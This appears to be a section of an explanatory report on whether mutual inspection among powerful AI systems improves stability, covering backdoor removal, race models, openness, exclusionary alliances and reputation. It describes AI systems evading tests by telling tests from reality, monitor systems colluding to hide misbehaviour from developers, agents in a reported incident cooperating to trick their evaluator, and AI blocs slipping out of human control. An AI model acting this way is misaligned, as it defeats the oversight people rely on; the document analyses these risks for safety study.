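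*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that the answer for x equals the answer for x + r minus the answer for r. A user who wants the answer for x can pick a random r, ask the model about x + r and r separately, and subtract. Each question looks random, so it is very unlikely to contain the trigger. The method depends on knowing that the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure, and no one knows of such a structure for decisions about whether to keep a promise.

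### When one side reads better than the other

A more capable system may be able to read a less capable one that can't read it in return. This helps if the more capable side needs reassurance. Alice has to trust Bobble's AI, so the AI's ability to simulate her wouldn't help her if she couldn't simulate it. In the preventive-war example, A has to rely on a promise from B, which is growing stronger. If B also gets better at hiding its intentions, A may lose its ability to read B before B has to keep the promise.

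Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues expect advanced AI to get better both at creating realistic tests and at distinguishing tests from reality, which could help it evade testing. They leave open which ability will improve faster. Leskelä adds that systems of similar overall ability may still have different blind spots, which could make it worthwhile for them to hide their intentions from each other.

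A and B could instead use the arbitrator that Leskelä proposes, but it might have to be far more capable than they are. Leskelä points out that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, even though humans have far more neural connections. The arbitrator would have to collect resources from A and B to keep its lead as they improved.

Avoiding war saves A and B only 0.2 together, so an arbitrator that did nothing else would be worth at most that much to them. Many systems could share the cost, and Leskelä thinks they might need the arbitrator only until they had made most of their valuable commitments. AI companies could set it up in advance, or AI systems could build it together early in their deployment. The systems would first have to communicate well enough to agree on the project. Once it was running, A and B would have to accept its verdicts largely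 because they had watched each other build it, since neither could read a system so much more capable than themselves.

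## Would several powerful AI systems be more stable if they could inspect each other?

A multipolar world has several powerful AI systems, none of which can dominate the rest. Calling such a world stable may mean that the systems don't go to war, that no single system or owner ends up in charge, or that people stay in control. Inspection can improve one kind of stability and weaken another. If two systems inspect each other's goals and merge, they avoid a war between themselves, but everyone else then faces a much stronger opponent. A dozen systems could avoid war for centuries while ignoring what people want.

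### How inspection could keep the peace

Leskelä thinks a world with several AI systems might resemble today's international relations, in which states can't reliably bind themselves to peace and so keep paying for weapons. Even without binding promises, inspection could help by removing the advantage of surprise. In the earlier first-strike example, the attacker wins with probability 0.65 and attacking is worth 0.55 of the prize, more than the half it already has. If each side could see the other's preparations and get ready in time, the attacker's chance might fall to 0.58. Attacking would then be worth 0.48, and both sides would rather keep their half. This doesn't work against attacks that can be prepared faster than an inspection can be done, which may include many cyberattacks.

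Inspection could also make limits on growth enforceable. A rising system that slows down to avert a preventive war by a rival risks falling behind a third system. If all three could inspect one another, each could limit its growth on condition that the other two did the same.

Monitoring might also take less work. Ten systems that each inspect all the others must carry out 90 inspections, but ten would be enough if they all trusted one inspector to examine each system and sign a report.

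### When knowing who leads makes a race more dangerous

Before several powerful AI systems can coexist, people have to build them, and the builders may cut corners to finish first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a model of such a race:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete).
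3. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's precautions. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team gets 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is large, differences in capability matter a lot and a team gains relatively little by skipping precautions.

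For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 2, enmity 0.5 | µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **Only its own capability** | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| **Both capabilities** | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In the first column, teams that know nothing take full precautions. If one team cut its precautions to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 0.5 to about 0.55. But its AI would work only nine times in ten, so its average payoff would fall slightly.

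A weaker team takes more risks if it knows only its own capability, because it must assume it is probably behind. A disaster is therefore likely only if both teams are weak, since otherwise the stronger team, which takes fewer risks, wins.

When both capabilities are public, the weaker team drops all its precautions, and the leader can take precautions only as large as its lead. If the lead is 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%. Two teams are more often close in capability than both weak, so public knowledge is the most dangerous case here. But in the last column, where capability matters little and the teams are less hostile, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

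In this model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. A team whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

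Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that teams are at least as safe when they don't know their own capability as when they do. But they find that public knowledge of capability is usually safer than private knowledge, unless the race is very decisive. In the case they plot, with a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, which of the two is safer changes when m is about 6.

When two teams are equally capable and know it, greater decisiveness can lead both to take fewer precautions. If their enmity is 1, each team tries to maximise its level of precautions multiplied by its chance of winning. In equilibrium, both choose a level of 2/m, where m is decisiveness, or 1 if m is below 2.

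| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| **6** | 65% | 0.33 | 67% |
| **20** | 88% | 0.1 | 90% |

When a small lead can decide the race, teams that see they are level give up almost all their precautions to get one. As luck becomes more important, these teams quickly become more careful. Teams that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because the main danger comes from teams that think they are behind. When capabilities are public, a team can also see that it is hopelessly behind and stop taking such risks.

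The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how much luck matters in a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to matter most early on. In the race for the atomic bomb, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the US government could predict fairly accurately how long the bomb would take. It spent far more to speed up the work, and went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, inspecting a rival's capabilities would help early in the race but be dangerous near the end, when inspection tools are likely to be at their best.

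Other cases suggest that learning a rival's true strength can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. An inspection in 1957 might have prevented much of this buildup. The launch of Sputnik that same year sped up the space race, because it showed the Americans that they had a close rival, and they hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. They also mention a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a large gap between bitter enemies makes a race more dangerous.

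In both papers, teams may learn each other's capabilities but can't make agreements about precautions. In the example with two equal teams and an m of 6, each team wins half the time with an AI that works a third of the time, so each gets 1/6. If both took full precautions, each would get 1/2. But if only one did, the other could get 0.62 by cutting its precautions to about 0.78. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, and teams that could inspect each other's precautions could escape it by making their own conditional on what the other team does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might make agreements about precautions when a race is particularly dangerous, and Emery-Xu and colleagues propose studying such agreements. So the models give a reason to worry about inspection that can show which team is ahead but not whether each team is being careful.

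### What should developers show?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) considers what would happen if human developers published different kinds of information. Much of his reasoning also applies to AI systems that read each other.

| What developers share | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety techniques** | Outsiders can use and improve them | They may reveal other secrets |
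| **Goals and plans** | Rivals may trust each other more | Little, in Bostrom's view |
| **Capabilities** | Society has more time to prepare | The race may become fiercer |
| **Code and research** | One group is less likely to keep all the benefits | The leader loses its lead |

The leading developer may need its head start to make its system safe. Bostrom imagines a developer that has a working AI but needs another six months to build and test controls for it. If it is nine months ahead, it can finish this work and still be first. If its rivals can read its code and cut its lead to three months, it has to choose between safety and winning. The same problem arises if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one, as in Bostrom's example of a safe AI that is a hundred times slower.

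Bostrom welcomes openness about goals because competitors that expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to rush. The race model supports this, since two equal teams with an m of 6 double their precautions from 0.33 to 0.67 when their enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. Bostrom suggests that developers could bring their interests closer together by owning shares in one another, running joint research projects, or letting a neutral third party monitor their progress.

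But showing goals reduces enmity only if the other side finds those goals acceptable. A system that inspects a rival and learns that the rival would leave it nothing has more reason to take risks. AI systems may also be unable to show their goals without showing their capabilities, since a neural network's weights contain both. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing a statement of its goals, but a statement is much easier to fake.

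Bostrom thinks openness about code is less risky while advanced AI is still far off, because the information would spread anyway before the final stage. A developer could start open and close up later. But if it can close up whenever it likes, its openness doesn't commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

### What rivals can see, they can attack

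Inspection may also provoke the war it is supposed to prevent. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state gets imperfect information about a rival's weapons programme. In that model, the estimated time until the weapon is ready predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. Rivals of an AI project could relax if inspectors found that it was years from a breakthrough, but they might conclude that they had to attack immediately if it was weeks away.

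South Africa avoided this danger by hiding its nuclear programme. It built six weapons between 1979 and 1990, while other countries suspected what it was doing but didn't know how far it had got. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, its secrecy led to no arms race and at most a moderate international response. AI developers have to worry about their own governments too. Bostrom points out that openness about capabilities would help a government see exactly when and where to intervene if it wanted to take over a leading project.

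Arms control therefore faces a trade-off. Inspectors have to see enough to catch a cheater but not so much that they learn how to defeat an honest party. Suppose an agreement to limit growth would save each of two systems 0.1, and they can choose between three levels of inspection:

| What inspectors examine | Violations caught | Each side's loss from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of chips** | 30% | 0.02 |
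| **A sample of what the chips compute** | 60% | 0.06 |
| **All code and plans** | 95% | 0.15 |

If catching half of all violations is enough to deter cheating, the systems can inspect samples, and each gains 0.04. If they have to catch 80%, they need a full inspection, and each side would lose more from that than the agreement saves. They then go without an agreement, although both would benefit from one they could verify while revealing less.

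AI systems might avoid this trade-off by using the sealed environments described earlier. But if one leaks, the damage may last longer than in ordinary arms control. A navy can move a submarine after an enemy learns where it is, but a weakness spread through a system's weights is hard to remove, and every copy of the system has it.

### Alliances that leave others out

Suppose three equally strong systems, A, B and C, each hold a third of everything. If A and B attacked C together, they would win with probability 0.9, and the war would use up 0.1 of what there is. An attack is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to them together, more than the 0.67 they hold now. Distrust may still stop them, because once C is gone, whichever of the two has gained more could turn on the other. Both may therefore prefer to keep C around.

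If A and B can read each other and bind themselves to an even split, this obstacle disappears. C then has to give up enough to leave them with 0.8 together, so it keeps at most 0.2. No war breaks out, but C has lost at least 0.13 because A and B can now make a binding agreement. C could be an opaque AI system or a human government that can't read AI systems or make decisions as quickly as they can.

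Such alliances might grow very large. Dai suggested that merged AI systems can avoid the internal conflicts that help limit the size of companies. If so, each merger might make the next more attractive, because systems outside the largest bloc would get worse and worse terms.

The earlier objections to merging also apply here, such as the difficulty of isolating and combining the goals of neural networks. Leskelä adds that some pairs of systems will be able to verify each other's promises much more easily than others, depending on their designs, locations, histories and willingness to cooperate. The first blocs may therefore form among similar systems, such as those from one developer, and several blocs could balance each other. These objections make a single merger of all the systems less likely, but they do little to help someone in C's position, because two similar systems are enough to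 form a bloc.

Whether a single winner would be bad depends on how it came about. Bostrom calls a world with one coordinated decision-maker at the top a singleton, and stresses that many people's wishes could still shape it. He thinks a singleton might be safer. If future technology made it cheap to engineer an organism that devastated the natural environment and very expensive to stop one, a world with many independent powers would probably suffer such an attack or accident eventually. A merger of AI systems could produce the coordination needed to prevent this, but its founders, who might not include any people, would decide whose goals it pursued.

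### Would the systems keep each other in check?

Bostrom doubts that people in a multipolar world can rely on other AI systems to contain one that escapes human control. Modern humans competed with one another while other human species were still alive, but that competition did little to help those species survive. Bostrom also suggests a comparison with seventeenth-century Europe, in which AI systems are the strong states and human populations are small principalities trying to join the winning side.

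Similar systems may also fail together. If each of three systems has an independent 5% chance of a flaw that lets it escape human control, the chance that all three have such a flaw is 1 in 8,000. If they are copies of one design, that chance is 5%. But the chance that at least one system is flawed is also 5% for copies, compared with about 14% for independent designs. Independent designs are therefore better if two sound systems can contain a flawed one, and copies are better if a single flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

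Inspection may make AI systems more alike. Systems with similar designs can probably read each other more easily, so they may get better deals from each other, which would give owners a reason to choose the most common design. Bostrom thinks openness about code has a similar effect, because it makes it easier for developers to reuse the same programs instead of inventing their own.

Systems that are individually sound can still produce a disaster by interacting in unexpected ways. Bostrom's example is the "flash crash" in the US stock market in May 2010, which showed that even very simple algorithms can cause this kind of failure. Inspecting each program separately might not reveal what they will do together.

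### When cooperation is collusion

Developers also have AI systems check each other. Two systems may challenge each other's arguments, a method called debate, or one may watch the other for signs of misbehaviour. Duclaux and colleagues define collusion as coordination that serves the systems' own preferences but defeats the purpose of such an arrangement. If each system is tempted to report the other, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet.

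With the payoffs of the disk-sharing game, two systems that both stay silent get 2 each, and one that reports a silent partner gets 3. As the section on noisy inspection showed, silence can be an equilibrium if each system would notice at least a third of the other's attempts to defect. The developer might try to prevent collusion by raising the reward for reporting a silent partner:

| Reward for reporting a silent partner | Defections the systems must notice to keep colluding |
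|---|---|
| **3** | 33% |
| **6** | 67% |
| **20** | 90% |

Larger rewards help only if the systems read each other imperfectly. No such reward is large enough for systems that read each other perfectly, because a partner would always foresee the report and make its own, leaving both with 0.

The developer could instead reward reports even when both systems make one. If each system then got 2.5, reporting would always be better than the 2 they get by staying silent, however well they could read each other. The developer would then need to verify the reports, because otherwise the systems could get the reward by inventing problems.

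Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling what the systems can learn about each other, which conflicts with the case for mutual inspection. The transparency that helps two rival powers keep a peace agreement could also help two AI systems hide something from the people who run them.

AI systems can already coordinate without reading each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describing how agents in the Hugging Face incident worked together to trick their evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The agents did not inspect each other's code, so preventing inspection would not have stopped them.

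### While only some systems are readable

AI systems are unlikely to become readable all at once. Leskelä thinks early systems may be opaque and some of their successors may be redesigned to be clearer. If so, readable and opaque systems will coexist for a while.

The benefits of inspection may come slowly at first, because two systems can verify each other's promises only if both can be inspected. Ten systems form 45 pairs, but if only three of the systems can be inspected, only three pairs can verify each other's promises.

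| Readable systems out of ten | Pairs that can verify each other | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | 2% |
| **5** | 10 | 22% |
| **8** | 28 | 62% |
| **10** | 45 | 100% |

When five of ten systems are readable, more than three quarters of all pairs still can't rely on mutual inspection. But if those five trust each other, they may already be a powerful bloc. They could therefore endanger outsiders well before inspection makes a general peace possible, if it ever does.

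Outsiders that foresee this may attack early. In the example with three systems, C holds a third now and expects at most 0.2 after A and B learn to trust each other. If C counts both periods equally, waiting is worth at most 0.53 to it. C will attack now if it values a war that stops the alliance at more than that, just as a declining state may start a preventive war.

A and B could avoid this by promising to leave C its third. As in the preventive-war example, one-way inspection would be enough, provided C can read the bloc. If A and B can read each other but C can't read either of them, C bears the disadvantages of their alliance without the protection of their promises.

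Systems that can't inspect each other may rely on reputation instead. Reputation works for small, repeated deals, but Leskelä warns that it is unreliable when the stakes are rising. A system with long-term plans has good reason to be honest while little is at stake, whatever it intends to do later. When a single victory could eliminate a rival, the system has fewer future dealings to protect, so its record of keeping promises is no longer strong evidence that it will keep the next one.

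People may be unable to inspect the systems that form a bloc, and they would have to rely on a track record from when those systems were weaker. An agreement between AI systems to respect human interests would protect people only if people could verify and enforce it, or if enough of the systems held the others to it.
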